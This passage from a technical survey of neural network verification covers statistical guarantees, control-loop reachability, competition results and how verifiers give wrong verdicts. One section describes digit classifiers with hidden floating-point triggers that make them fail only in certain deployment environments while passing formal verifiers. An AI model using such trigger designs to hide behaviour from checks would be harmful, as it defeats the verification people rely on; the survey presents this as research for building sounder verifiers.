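With ℓ = m, the method uses the largest score and the confidence is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ, the same as in the zero-failure bound. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) reports 99.9% for both the coverage 1 − ε and the confidence with 9,230 calibration samples, the smallest number that achieves both when the method uses the second-largest score.

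Conformal prediction is often presented with a weaker, marginal guarantee, which averages coverage over all possible calibration sets. For the second-largest of 9,230 scores, the marginal coverage is about 99.98%. This is higher than 99.9%, but a user has only one calibration set, and an unlucky one can give lower coverage. The two-level statement makes this risk explicit.

Tumlin and colleagues tested the method on three randomly chosen queries for TinyYOLO, an object detector. Each took about two minutes on a GPU and returned "unsat". For each query, this means with 99.9% confidence that a violation has at most a 0.1% probability under D. Direct sampling could have established the same bound with 6,905 clean samples and no surrogate. For a single known property, the direct test is therefore simpler, and it can't fail because of a poor surrogate.

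An output set is more useful when there are many properties to check. Hashemi and colleagues study segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image, in one case 720 × 960 pixels. A separate 99.9% guarantee for each pixel would be useless for the whole image, because the 691,200 risks of 0.1% add up to far more than 1. A single output set covers all pixels together, so the 99.9% applies to the whole image. A pixel counts as robust if the lowest possible score of its original label is above the highest possible score of every other label.

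In the earlier method, the surrogate was hard to train when many pixels could vary, and the proof methods ran out of time or memory even on this small network. Hashemi and colleagues replace the surrogate with what they call a clipping block. They collect a few thousand outputs of the real network and form their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them all. For each calibration input, they find the point in the hull closest to the network's output and treat the difference between the two as the error. The hull replaces the surrogate's output set, so the method needs no training or proof. To keep the calculation manageable, they first compress the outputs to a few dimensions.

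With this change, each analysis of the 720 × 960 network took 18.3 minutes on average, using 8,000 calibration samples, with 99.9% coverage and 99.7% confidence. The network has 12.5 million parameters, and the perturbations could affect the entire image.

### Which distribution?

All these results except the proofs depend on D, and a convenient choice of D can make a fragile network look safe. In the earlier example, the margin is linear and equally steep in each of 3,072 pixel values. If each pixel can move by at most ε, and the label changes once the margin has fallen by 320 times the effect of moving one pixel by ε, an attacker can change the label by moving every pixel about a tenth of ε in the right direction. Under uniform random changes, a fall that large is ten standard deviations from the average and has a probability below 10⁻²¹. No feasible number of samples would reveal the problem,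 and a very small statistical bound on the probability of a label change would be correct.

Mangal and colleagues reply that many networks face no attacker. They argue that in such settings some inputs near a given point are more likely than others, and a failure on an extremely improbable one may be acceptable. This seems right for sensor noise, for example, if D describes the noise realistically. Their suggestion to use a standard distribution when the real one is unknown is harder to justify, as the example with uniform changes shows.

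Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, would take D from the way the system is used. Software engineers call the probability of each input in operation the operational profile. The probability of an error under this profile is

the sum, over all inputs x, of the profile's probability of x wherever the network's answer is wrong.

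For a classifier, this equals the probability of failure on a random demand, a measure that the safety standard IEC 61508 already uses. Bensalem and colleagues argue that failures are too easy to find for anyone to expect a perfect neural network, so a statistical guarantee is the realistic goal.

The operational profile, which is the distribution of inputs a network receives in use, differs from the distribution in a typical robustness query. A bound for random changes to one photograph applies only to inputs near that photograph. To bound the failure rate in use, we would have to draw the photographs themselves from the operational profile and know the correct answer for each.

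### Shift and adversaries

Even a well-chosen D can become outdated. Bensalem and colleagues point out that learned components often work in open, changing environments, such as city traffic. If the new distribution D′ never makes any set of inputs more than c times as likely as D does, the violation probability under D′ is at most c·p. This bound is useful when there are few input variables. But with 3,072 independent pixel values, a density only 1% higher for each pixel gives c = 1.01³⁰⁷², or about 2 × 10¹³.

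Another measure is the total variation distance τ, the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to the same set of inputs. The violation probability under D′ is at most p + τ. To guarantee a violation probability of at most 0.001 in use with τ = 0.0005, we need p = 0.0005, which takes twice as many clean samples as before. If τ is 0.001 or more, no number of samples from D is enough.

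Robust conformal inference builds such an allowance into the output set, so the guarantee holds for every distribution within a chosen distance of D. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) applies it to systems that change over time and stresses the need to use data efficiently. The user still has to choose the distance, and samples from D alone give no information about future conditions. Bensalem and colleagues' safety criteria include monitoring the inputs during operation, which can at least show when the assumption no longer holds.

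An allowance of this kind does not cover an attacker who can choose any input in X, because the attacker can pick a violating input every time, however small its probability under D. A statistical bound therefore gives no protection if the query is about security, and any further computing time should go to stronger attacks or a longer proof search.

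## Networks inside a control loop

A network that steers a vehicle influences its own later inputs, because each output moves the vehicle and changes what the sensors measure next. The property to verify therefore concerns trajectories, the sequences of states that the vehicle passes through, and proofs about single outputs don't establish it. Katz and colleagues proved that ACAS Xu networks give acceptable advisories in several kinds of situation. But in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the early networks in closed loop, where the advisories affect the aircraft's motion, and found the system unsafe.

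Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems*, model such a loop with two equations, which in their simplest form are

dx/dt = f(x(t), u(t)),

u(t) = Φ(x(tₖ)) from time tₖ until time tₖ₊₁.

Here x is the state, such as positions and speeds, f describes the plant (the physical system under control), and Φ is the network. The network receives the state at fixed sampling times, and its output stays constant between them. The system is safe up to time T if no trajectory from the starting set X₀ enters the unsafe set by then. Other properties require every trajectory to reach a goal.

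Changing a controller's sampling times can change the verdict. ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition for verification tools, with a category for neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a pendulum whose controller acts every 0.05 seconds. Three tools proved its property. A fourth, immrax, which can only model controllers that react continuously, found a violation.

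### A loop to follow by hand

Let x be a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane. In each step, x becomes 2x + u, where the controller sets u to −1.5x but cannot go below −1 or above 1. Two ReLU neurons are enough to compute this:

u = ReLU(1 − 1.5x) − ReLU(−1 − 1.5x) − 1.

The property is that from every start between 0 and 1.5, x stays at or below 2 for five steps.

Up to x = 2/3, the controller halves x in each step. Beyond that, u stays at −1 and the next state is 2x − 1, which is smaller than x if x is below 1 and larger if x is above 1. If a vehicle starts above 1, its distance from 1 doubles in each step. After five steps it is at 1 + 32(x₀ − 1), which exceeds 2 if the start x₀ is above 1.03125. The property is false, but it holds for about two thirds of the starting set.

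### Simulating the whole system

To search for a violation, a tool picks a starting state, simulates the whole system and records the smallest margin along the trajectory. In the example, this is the smallest value of 2 − x over the five steps. A start at 1.25 leads to 1.5, 2 and 3, so the smallest margin is negative and the property fails. The attacks on single networks also work here, with the starting state as the input.

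Long trajectories make gradients harder to use. Above x = 1, a small change in the starting state grows by a factor of 2 per step, or about 10¹⁵ over 50 steps. Near the centre of the lane, such a change shrinks just as quickly. A search that only compares margins does not use these very large or very small gradients.

A simulated violation also needs more checking than a counterexample to a single network. Computers solve the plant's equations approximately, so a run that barely enters the unsafe set in simulation might stay outside it in the exact model. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, simulates random runs. If one violates the property, CORA computes guaranteed limits around that run to confirm the violation. According to Sasaki and colleagues, JuliaReach also computes guaranteed limits around a single run when trying to refute a property.

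### Enclosing every trajectory

Reachability analysis looks for a proof by enclosing all the states that the system can reach. The method of Xiang and colleagues repeats the same calculation for each sampling period:

1. Take a set that contains every possible state at time tₖ.
2. Compute a range that contains every output of the network on this set.
3. Use a tool for differential equations to enclose every state that the plant can reach before tₖ₊₁ with controls in this range.
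4. Take the enclosure at tₖ₊₁ as the new set and repeat until time T.

If none of the enclosures touches the unsafe set, the system is safe up to T. If one does, the verdict is "unknown", because the enclosure may contain states that no trajectory reaches.

Errors in the enclosures build up because each step starts from the previous enclosure. Suppose the vehicle starts between 0 and 0.1, and we use interval propagation. Then 2x lies between 0 and 0.2 and u between −0.15 and 0, so the next state lies between −0.15 and 0.2. The second step gives −0.6 to 0.625 and the third gives −2.14 to 2.15, which touches the unsafe set. The true states after three steps lie between 0 and 0.0125.

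Interval arithmetic loses the link between each state and its control. It combines the largest x with the control for the smallest x, so the computed range becomes 3.5 times wider at each step, while the true range halves. Over five steps, the computed range grows by a factor of about 525. Splitting the starting range into boxes would work only if each box were about 525 times narrower than the precision needed at the end. With several state variables, the boxes would have to be that narrow in every variable.

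Better tools keep track of how the network's output depends on the state. CROWN-Reach, which extends α,β-CROWN to control loops, bounds the output with linear functions of the state and combines them with polynomial models of the plant. In the example, keeping u = −1.5x as a formula gives 2x + u = 0.5x, with no error. Some error usually remains, and it can build up over many control steps. One ARCH-COMP benchmark balances a pole on a cart for 10 seconds with a control step every 0.02 seconds, which makes 500 steps. Sasaki and colleagues report that most tools could not analyse this benchmark.

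The shape of the enclosure also matters. If the reachable states form a thin diagonal strip, an upright box around them contains many unreachable states, which the next step carries forward. This is called the wrapping effect. *ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022) simulates sample trajectories and rotates each box to match the directions in which the sampled states spread out. It then computes guaranteed bounds in those directions, so an unrepresentative sample can make the box larger than necessary but can't invalidate the proof.

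### Using simulations to decide where to split

Xiang and colleagues use simulations of the network alone to guide the splitting in step 2. On a model of a robotic arm, this gave the same result as their earlier method with about 3% of the computation.

Sampling inputs can show where splitting won't help. In the two-neuron network from the earlier sections, suppose the sampled outputs include 0 and 2. The final output range must then contain everything from 0 to 2. Interval propagation gives 0 to 2 on the half of the box where x₁ is at most 0, so splitting that half further can't narrow the final range. It gives 0 to 4 on the other half, so that half is worth splitting.

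Simulations of the whole loop can guide the splitting of the starting set in a similar way. A combined procedure looks like this:

1. Divide the starting set into a few boxes.
2. Simulate the system from several points in each box, and search for smaller margins near the worst ones.
3. Confirm each violation with guaranteed limits around that run. One confirmed violation refutes the original query.
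4. Set aside every box that contains a violation, since no proof can cover the whole box. To save its safe part, halve the box and return each half to step 2.
5. Run reachability analysis on the other boxes, and record those that it proves.
6. Where the proof fails, compare the enclosure with the simulated trajectories from the same box. If the trajectories come close to the unsafe set, search there again. If they stay well away from it, the enclosure is probably too loose, so split the box.
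7. To choose the direction of the split, vary one starting coordinate at a time in simulation, and halve the one that moves the trajectory most.
8. Stop when the time runs out, and list the boxes that are still unknown.

The simulations affect only the order of the work. The boxes still cover the whole starting set, so a misleading sample wastes time but can't cause the analysis to miss a region.

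In the lane example, we can start with boxes from 0 to 0.5, 0.5 to 1 and 1 to 1.5. Simulation finds a violation in the third, and reachability analysis that keeps the link between x and u proves the first two. If we halve the third box four times, each time keeping the half nearer to 1, we get the range from 1 to 1.03125, which the analysis can also prove. The violation refutes the query, but we now know that the property holds for every start from 0 to 1.03125.

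This proof covers only five steps. A vehicle that starts at 1.03 passes the five-step check but reaches 2.92 in the sixth step. Teuber (2025) stresses in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* that a control system must be safe throughout its operation, which requires a proof without a time limit. One way to get one is to find a set that no trajectory leaves. Here, the range from 0 to 1 works because every state in it leads to a state that is also in it.

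### The double pendulum at ARCH-COMP

The 2026 competition ran four tools on 12 benchmarks, all on the same server. One benchmark is a double pendulum, two linked rods that a network is meant to keep upright by applying torques at the joints. Its state consists of two angles and two angular velocities, each starting between 1.0 and 1.3.

There are two controllers with different properties. For the one labelled "less robust", all four values must stay between −1.7 and 2 for one second. For the "more robust" one, they must stay between −1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 seconds. Both controllers act 20 times in the period. Sasaki and colleagues report these results:

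| Tool | "Less robust" controller | Time (s) | "More robust" controller | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | Unknown | 5.6 | Refuted | 5.6 |
| CROWN-Reach | Proved, with 225 boxes | 67.3 | Refuted | 1.2 |
| JuliaReach | Proved, with 72 boxes | 824.7 | Refuted | 0.4 |

The two controllers had to meet different limits over different periods, so the verdicts don't show which controller is better. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both refuted one property by starting all four values at 1.3, the highest allowed. Proving the other property took CROWN-Reach 57 times as long and JuliaReach about 2,100 times as long, which is a good reason to simulate before attempting a proof.

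Despite its "unknown" result, CORA did best of the three tools on a quadrotor benchmark. It proved the property in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 boxes and almost an hour, and JuliaReach's enclosure was too loose. A portfolio of tools therefore looks useful for control loops too. All the controllers in the competition are small, with at most a thousand neurons.

Another benchmark, a vertical collision avoidance system, has a pilot in the loop. The network advises a climb or descent, and the pilot chooses how hard to accelerate. Some tools can't handle all the possible choices, so the organisers let them assume the pilot follows a fixed rule. For an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, and disproved it if the pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer together.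 Neither rule covers a pilot who varies the choice.

### A collision-avoidance system with a fallback

A designer can also require the network to copy a controller that people already trust, instead of enclosing trajectories. Damour and colleagues (2021) do this for ACAS Xu in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. They define correct behaviour by the original lookup tables, because these are part of a recognised standard. The tables take up 4 gigabytes, and few memory devices that large meet the requirements for aircraft. The networks that would replace them take up 3 megabytes (Pagetti, 2023).

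The values listed in the tables divide the input space into boxes. For each box, Damour and colleagues compare the advisories that the tables can give anywhere inside it with those that the networks can give. The box passes if

networks' advisories ⊆ tables' advisories.

DeepPoly, a bound propagation method similar to CROWN, checks every box first. Two complete solvers, Reluplex and Planet, then check the boxes it leaves undecided. For each of three network designs, DeepPoly took 14 to 16 minutes and the complete solvers took 48 to 63 hours. The undecided boxes were mostly in areas where the system orders a turn, because the tables' scores for different advisories are close there. The procedure includes no attack, but with so few varying inputs, a short one might have refuted many of the failing boxes and reduced solver time.

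In flight, a small program finds which box the aircraft is in. If the box passed, the networks give the advisory. If it failed, the system uses an extract of the original tables that covers only the failed boxes. The extract could also cover boxes on which a solver timed out, since the choice between networks and tables depends only on whether a proof exists.

Damour and colleagues tested the design at fixed speeds for the two aircraft, which leaves three variables and 304,000 boxes. They report the memory needed to store the failed boxes, and each box takes 24 bytes. With the network design from the Reluplex work, the failed boxes take 974 kilobytes, so there are about 41,000 of them, or 13% of the total. With either of two designs of their own, the failed boxes take about 4 kilobytes, so there are about 170, or 0.06%. These networks were trained on the complete tables because the aim was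 to copy the tables, not to generalise from them.

The system may spend more or less than 0.06% of its operating time in the 0.06% of boxes with failures. If those boxes lie where the system orders turns, aircraft may enter them far more often in close encounters than in ordinary flight.

The test is also weaker than exact agreement. In 87% of the boxes, the tables give only one advisory, so networks that pass must give the same one. In the others, the networks may give an advisory that the tables give only at a different point in the same box. The test therefore guarantees identical outputs only in boxes with a single advisory, although Damour and colleagues claim that the outputs are guaranteed to be exactly the same. If the two systems agreed everywhere, they would produce the same trajectories, and any safety result for the tables would apply to the networks. But a different advisory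 in a box with several could change the trajectory, so closed-loop analysis is still necessary. Damour and colleagues plan to add simulation and reachability analysis of the whole system.

Covering all speeds would be much harder. The five-variable input space has about 36.8 billion boxes, 121,000 times as many as with fixed speeds. If 0.06% of them failed, listing those at 40 bytes each would take about 880 megabytes, and the solvers would need more than 600 years to check them at the same rate. Damour and colleagues say the fixed speeds are usually the worst case, but that is not enough to prove anything about other speeds.

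### What to do with an unknown region

Splitting the boxes further makes sense if simulated trajectories stay well away from the unsafe set and each round of splitting proves a good share of the remaining volume safe. If the enclosures still grow too quickly, another tool may help more than smaller boxes, as CORA did on the quadrotor.

**Restricting use** means allowing the system to operate only from states that a proof covers. In the lane example, the controller could take over only when x is between 0 and 1. The operator must be able to enforce the limit, and the proved region must be large enough to be useful. JuliaReach proved the quadrotor property for a starting set one hundredth as wide as the original in each of six variables, which is a trillionth of the original volume. On a spacecraft docking benchmark, halving the ranges of two velocities was enough to get a proof, which covered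 a quarter of the original starting set.

**Falling back on a trusted component** suits a small region that the system can't avoid. The system must switch while the fallback can still prevent harm. At x = 1.2 in the lane example, even the strongest allowed control gives 2 × 1.2 − 1 = 1.4, so no controller with the same limits can recover. A fallback would have to take over at or before x = 1.

The switch can also work without a map of proved regions. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) presents a flight demonstration in which a neural planner and a backup planner both propose ways to avoid another aircraft. Software predicts each plan's trajectory and chooses between the plans during the flight. The engineers also tested the system with a deliberately defective network. Such a switch can catch failures that no one found beforehand, but it depends on correct predictions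 of where both aircraft will go. In separate work, an analysis of a collision-avoidance network with Marabou showed that the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

**Retraining** is the better choice when a large share of the input space fails. The networks that Damour and colleagues designed and trained had about 240 times fewer failed boxes than the earlier design, which made the fallback small. Training can also make proofs easier. In an ARCH-COMP benchmark, a robot must drive around an obstacle to a goal, using either a standard controller or one trained on whole sets of states. Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA took 412 seconds on the standard controller and 2.3 seconds on the set-trained one, while JuliaReach could prove the property only for the set-trained one. But retraining changes the network everywhere, so regions that had already passed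 need new proofs too.

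## How verdicts go wrong and how to check them

A tool's verdict can be wrong, although the previous sections mostly took verdicts at face value. Tools contain bugs, some infer "proved" from samples, and a deployed network can compute slightly different numbers from the ones a solver analysed.

Running the network on the reported counterexample exposes a false "refuted", but a false "proved" comes with no counterexample to test. A pipeline also stops at the first definite verdict, so no later stage rechecks the query. Its "proved" is therefore only as reliable as the least reliable stage that can return it, however good the final solver is. The risk is even greater in a portfolio, which takes the fastest verdict, because a method that guesses usually finishes before one that constructs a proof.

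Whoever builds the pipeline should decide which stages may return "proved", and should exclude sampling and conformal prediction even if the tool prints "unsat".

### Wrong results at VNN-COMP 2025

The 2025 competition provides a rare public count of verifier errors. When Kaulen and colleagues reran the submitted counterexamples, they found that some broke the property on one machine but not on another because of rounding. They therefore published results under two criteria. The strict one accepts a counterexample only if it breaks the property exactly on the organisers' machine, and the tolerant one also accepts an input that misses by up to 0.000001.

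| Tool | Wrong results, strict | Wrong results, tolerant | Source of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | Sentence classifiers (382) |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | SoundnessBench (18) |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | CIFAR-100 (19) |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | SoundnessBench (12) |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | MetaRoom, images from a slightly moved camera (2) |

These figures cover the competition's regular track, where α,β-CROWN and nnenum had no wrong results under either criterion. The tools' answers were the same in both counts, and the tolerance only changed which counterexamples counted as evidence that an answer was wrong. The counts also include violations that a tool reported without a valid counterexample, so not every error is a false proof.

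SobolBox moved most because it treats the output ranges of its samples as the true ranges. On the sentence classifiers, it returned at least 795 "unsat" answers for 1,080 queries. α,β-CROWN decided all 1,080 and proved only 433 of them unsat, so hundreds of SobolBox's answers were wrong. The strict count missed most of these errors because the counterexamples against them didn't pass the exact test.

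The strict results count 795 proofs by SobolBox and 647 refutations by α,β-CROWN as correct on the same 1,080 queries. These add up to 1,442, so the results contradict each other on at least 362 queries, which are counted as both proved and refuted.

NNV's errors are harder to explain. Of the 200 CIFAR-100 queries, α,β-CROWN proved 100, refuted 29 and left 71 open. NNV returned "unsat" on 190: all 171 without a known counterexample and 19 of the 29 with one. Those 19 answers were wrong under the tolerant criterion, and NNV's "unsat" carried little information about whether a counterexample existed. Kaulen and colleagues don't identify which of NNV's methods produced these verdicts. Conformal prediction is an obvious candidate, because NNV's developers added it for larger networks and it gives no proof, but a bug in the other methods could have the same effect.

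NNV also received credit for the 71 queries that α,β-CROWN left open, because nobody could refute them. The error counts are therefore lower limits. NNV led an object-detection benchmark in the extended track with 71 of 72 queries. No tool refuted any query on that benchmark, so a false proof there would have gone undetected.

The rankings make errors even harder to see, although a tool loses 150 points for a wrong verdict and earns 10 for a correct one. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100, and the others score in proportion to their points. A negative total counts as zero, so once a tool is below zero on a benchmark, more errors there don't lower its score. With the tolerance, SobolBox had −54,170 points on the sentence classifiers, yet its overall score fell only from 593 to 529 out of a possible 1,600. Someone choosing a prover should look at the error counts before the ranking.

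Neither the strict count nor the tolerance is right in every case. Every SoundnessBench query has a planted counterexample, so the 30 proofs that CORA and NeuralSAT returned on it were false, yet all of them earned credit under the strict count. On MetaRoom, PyRAT proved 97 of 100 queries and refuted three, while three other tools refuted five. If the two disputed counterexamples miss by less than a millionth, PyRAT may be correct and may have been penalised unfairly under the tolerance.

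Wooding (2026) announced broadly similar procedures for 2026 in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*. Under such rules, NNV and SobolBox would benefit from better attacks. On the sentence classifiers in 2025, NNV refuted 176 queries and SobolBox refuted 215, compared with 647 for α,β-CROWN. NNV refuted none of the CIFAR-100 queries. A tool that finds a violation won't then return "unsat", so better attacks should reduce false proofs, although inferring a proof from samples would still be unsafe.

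### Rounding and the order of operations

A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits. From 2²⁴ (16,777,216) upwards, this format has no room for odd numbers, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. As a result,

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 = 1,

if the computer works from left to right. With 64-bit numbers, both give 1.

A neuron may add up thousands of products. The order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and the batch size, which is the number of inputs the network processes at once. On parallel hardware, the order can also vary between runs. Most solvers model the network with real numbers, where the order doesn't affect the sum.

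Rounding can also break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function that computes x/(1 + |x|). For real numbers, a larger x never gives a smaller result. In 32-bit arithmetic, x = 15 gives 0.9375, but x = 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994. The second x is larger by 2.9 millionths, but rounding makes the denominator larger by 3.8 millionths, which lowers the quotient.

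Careful verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the final range contains the exact result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that for sums of fixed numbers, this range also contains the floating-point result if the deployed network adds in the same order as the verifier. If the network adds in a different order, its result can fall outside the range.

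A verifier that adds 512 ones, then 2⁵³, then −2⁵³ in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic makes no rounding errors, so its range is the single number 512. If the deployed network adds the same numbers but starts with 2⁵³, each 1 is lost to rounding, and subtracting 2⁵³ at the end leaves 0, which is outside the verifier's range.

### Networks built to behave differently in deployment

Szász and colleagues used such sums as triggers. They added a small detector neuron to a classifier for handwritten digits. The neuron's output depends on the precision or the order of the additions, and when it fires, a hidden mechanism changes the network's predictions. The network's accuracy is 98.11% when the detector doesn't fire and 0.11% when it does.

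They ran three order-based versions in eight environments, covering every combination of software library (PyTorch or Flux), processor (CPU or GPU) and batch size (1 or 10). They also tested ten verifier set-ups, including versions of β-CROWN and MIPVerify, on all the modified networks. A verifier passed if it declared none of the first 100 test images robust.

| Trigger | Environments where it fired | Verifier set-ups that passed |
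|---|---|---|
| Order of addition, easiest to detect | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Precision | Whenever the network ran at the targeted precision | 0 of 10 |

Changing only the batch size could activate a trigger. With PyTorch on a GPU, the version that was easiest to detect was 98.11% accurate on batches of ten images and 0.11% accurate on single images.

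The hardest version was never triggered, so the verifiers' proofs were arguably correct for every environment in the experiment. Szász and colleagues reply that a verifier should cover all the orders a complex system may use, because nobody can easily list them. That seems right if the network comes from someone the user doesn't trust, since an attacker who knows the deployment environment can design a trigger for it. A network from an honest source is unlikely to contain numbers like 2⁵³ that cancel exactly, and its rounding errors should usually be small compared with a comfortable margin.

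One remedy is to widen each sum by an allowance that holds in every order. For a sum of n terms, the rounding error is at most about

(n − 1) · u · (the sum of the terms' absolute values),

where u is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit and 2⁻⁵³ for 64-bit numbers. For the 512 ones, the allowance is about 1,026, so the range would include 0 and expose the trigger. But the allowance is loose for ordinary networks. If a neuron adds 1,000 terms whose absolute values total 100, it comes to 0.006 in 32-bit arithmetic, and later layers can magnify it. Proofs with thin margins would fail.

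Szász and colleagues don't offer a complete remedy. They expect practical verifiers to need strong assumptions about the deployment environment, ideally a fixed order of operations that the verifier can follow exactly. VNN-LIB 2.0 helps with precision by requiring queries to declare their numeric types, but a type alone doesn't determine the order of operations.

Another approach is to verify the program that will run, instead of the mathematical network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tests this on 912 small C programs with known answers, from single activation functions to full networks. On average, eight general-purpose software verifiers gave correct verdicts on 11% of the programs and incorrect verdicts on 3%, so roughly one in five definite verdicts was wrong. The verifiers couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time. This approach can't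 yet replace a neural network verifier.

### Replay in the deployment environment

The first check is to run the network on every counterexample with the same model file, library, processor, precision and batch size as in deployment. This run should also confirm that the input still lies in X after conversion to the deployed number format. It should ignore any output the tool supplies. At the 2025 competition, some tools omitted the outputs or submitted values that differed from the organisers' own run, so the organisers used only the inputs.

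A valid counterexample can fail when reloaded if it was saved with too few digits. A decimal number needs nine significant digits to identify a 32-bit floating-point value and 17 to identify a 64-bit one.

If a counterexample fails the replay, the verdict becomes "unknown", not "proved". The failed input is a good starting point for another attack because it lies close to a violation. It also helps to continue an attack past the first violation it finds. In the two-neuron network with t = 1.5, an attack might first cross the limit at y = 1.5000001, but rounding on another machine could bring that value back within the limit. A few more steps lead to y = 2, which exceeds the limit by more than any plausible rounding error.

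A fixed tolerance is a poor alternative because rounding errors grow with the size of the outputs. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.0000001 apart just above 1, but almost 0.000008 apart near 100. A tolerance of 0.000001 is smaller than that second gap.

Replay catches false refutations but does not check proofs. Running the ordinary test data in the deployment environment adds a little protection, since an accuracy of 0.11% would be obvious. The batch size also has to match the one used in deployment, because the GPU network that failed on single images would have passed a test with batches of ten.

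### Queries with known answers

The next check is to give the provers queries whose answers are already known. SoundnessBench contains only false queries, so any "proved" verdict is an error. α,β-CROWN had a perfect result in 2025, with 50 counterexamples, but this is slightly less impressive because its own team proposed the benchmark.

SAT ReLU, the logic-puzzle benchmark, has 50 true and 50 false queries and therefore tests both verdicts. Each network has one output that reaches 1 if the inputs solve the puzzle and another that detects inputs other than 0 and 1. The second output adds up

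x − ReLU(2x − 1)

over all inputs. This expression is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* describes how to generate solvable and unsolvable puzzles for a similar set of networks. The generator makes a solvable puzzle by choosing a solution first and then adding random clauses that agree with it. It makes an unsolvable puzzle by starting with the contradiction "x₁ and not x₁" and repeatedly replacing a clause c with two clauses, "c or x" and "c or not x". Whatever value x has, one of the two reduces to c, so the puzzle stays unsolvable.

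In 2025, CORA and NeuralSAT answered all 100 SAT ReLU queries correctly, but on the 50 SoundnessBench queries CORA returned 18 false proofs and NeuralSAT returned 12. Passing one set of queries is therefore not enough to show that a verifier is correct. SAT ReLU networks have a single hidden layer, and their weights are small whole numbers, so the arithmetic is exact at inputs of 0 and 1. Testing on them can't reveal a bug in the code for convolutions or one that depends on rounding.

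SobolBox made the same 33 errors on SAT ReLU under both criteria. It earned no credit on the 50 unsolvable puzzles, for which "unsat" was the right answer. Most of the errors were therefore probably reported violations that failed the replay by a wide margin. A benchmark containing only false queries might not have revealed this.

Users can also make such tests from their own network, and these should resemble the real work more closely. Each query that the attack has refuted can serve as a test. The user runs the provers on it with the attack switched off and treats any "proved" verdict as a bug. At Airbus, this would have supplied 442 tests for one network.

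These tests may be too easy, because violations that attacks find quickly tend to be large. We can build harder tests from failed attacks. If the smallest margin an attack found is M, then the property "the margin is always greater than M" is false, and the attack's best input proves it. In the small network, an attack that reaches y = 2 shows that y ≤ 1.999 is false. A prover with slightly wrong bounds is more likely to give a wrong answer on such a query than on one with a large violation.

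The tests should cover the whole pipeline as well as each prover. Otherwise they can miss errors in how stages pass results to each other, such as when one stage computes intermediate bounds for a smaller input set and the next applies them to all of X.

A clean result is only limited evidence that a prover is sound. If a prover wrongly proves none of 50 false queries, the zero-failure bound still allows it to wrongly prove up to 5.8% of similar queries, at 95% confidence. A benchmark without false queries gives no information about false proofs. The vision transformer benchmark has almost no false queries, and its proposers warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. The same team deliberately kept some false queries in the CIFAR-100 benchmark, about 18% of the set, and these exposed NNV as unsound.

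### A second solver

A second solver can check the first solver's verdicts on the actual queries rather than on substitute ones. If it refutes a query that the first solver proved, and replaying the counterexample on the network confirms it, the first solver has a bug. If both solvers prove the query, the verdict can be wrong only if both made an error.

The second solver can check a verdict only if it finishes the query. α,β-CROWN confirmed 100 of NNV's 190 "unsat" answers on CIFAR-100, contradicted 19 and left 71 unresolved. The unresolved queries are probably the harder ones, so the confirmed answers aren't a representative sample.

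Agreement between two solvers is most convincing when they share few methods and little code. Kaulen and colleagues note that the best tools are converging on one design, which combines bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound. A solver that works differently, such as nnenum with its star sets, might be a better partner for such a tool, even if it solves fewer queries. Shared libraries also make agreement less convincing, because they may cause both solvers to misread a network file in the same way.

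Adding more solvers will not expose a faulty assumption they all share. All ten set-ups missed the precision trigger, and an eleventh of the same type would hardly have helped. Solvers will also all return the wrong answer if the query is wrong. In ACAS Xu networks, for example, the lowest score determines the advisory, while in most classifiers the highest score determines the label. Someone who copies a robustness query from an image classifier to ACAS Xu will verify the opposite condition. Evaluating the query's output condition on a few inputs for which the right answer is obvious can catch this mistake.

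If only one solver supports the network, running it on an equivalent network can still catch some errors. ReluSplitter, a tool from George Mason University, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more unstable neurons. If the solver returns "proved" for one version and "refuted" for the other, one of the verdicts is wrong, even if nobody knows which. The solver also has to split more on the rewritten network, which exercises code that an easy query may never reach.

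### Proofs that a program can check

The strongest check on "proved" is a certificate, a record of the proof that a separate, much simpler program can verify. For the two-neuron network with t = 2.5, the certificate could list the three final cases from branch and bound with a bound for each:

- If z₁ ≤ 0, then y = ReLU(z₂) ≤ z₂/2 + 1 = (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 ≤ 2.
- If z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0, then y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.
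- If z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0, then y = 2x₁ ≤ 2.

The checker confirms that the cases cover the whole box and that each inequality follows from the limits on x₁ and x₂. It can use exact fractions, so it doesn't rely on the solver's rounded arithmetic. The program is short because it doesn't need the solver's code for choosing splits.

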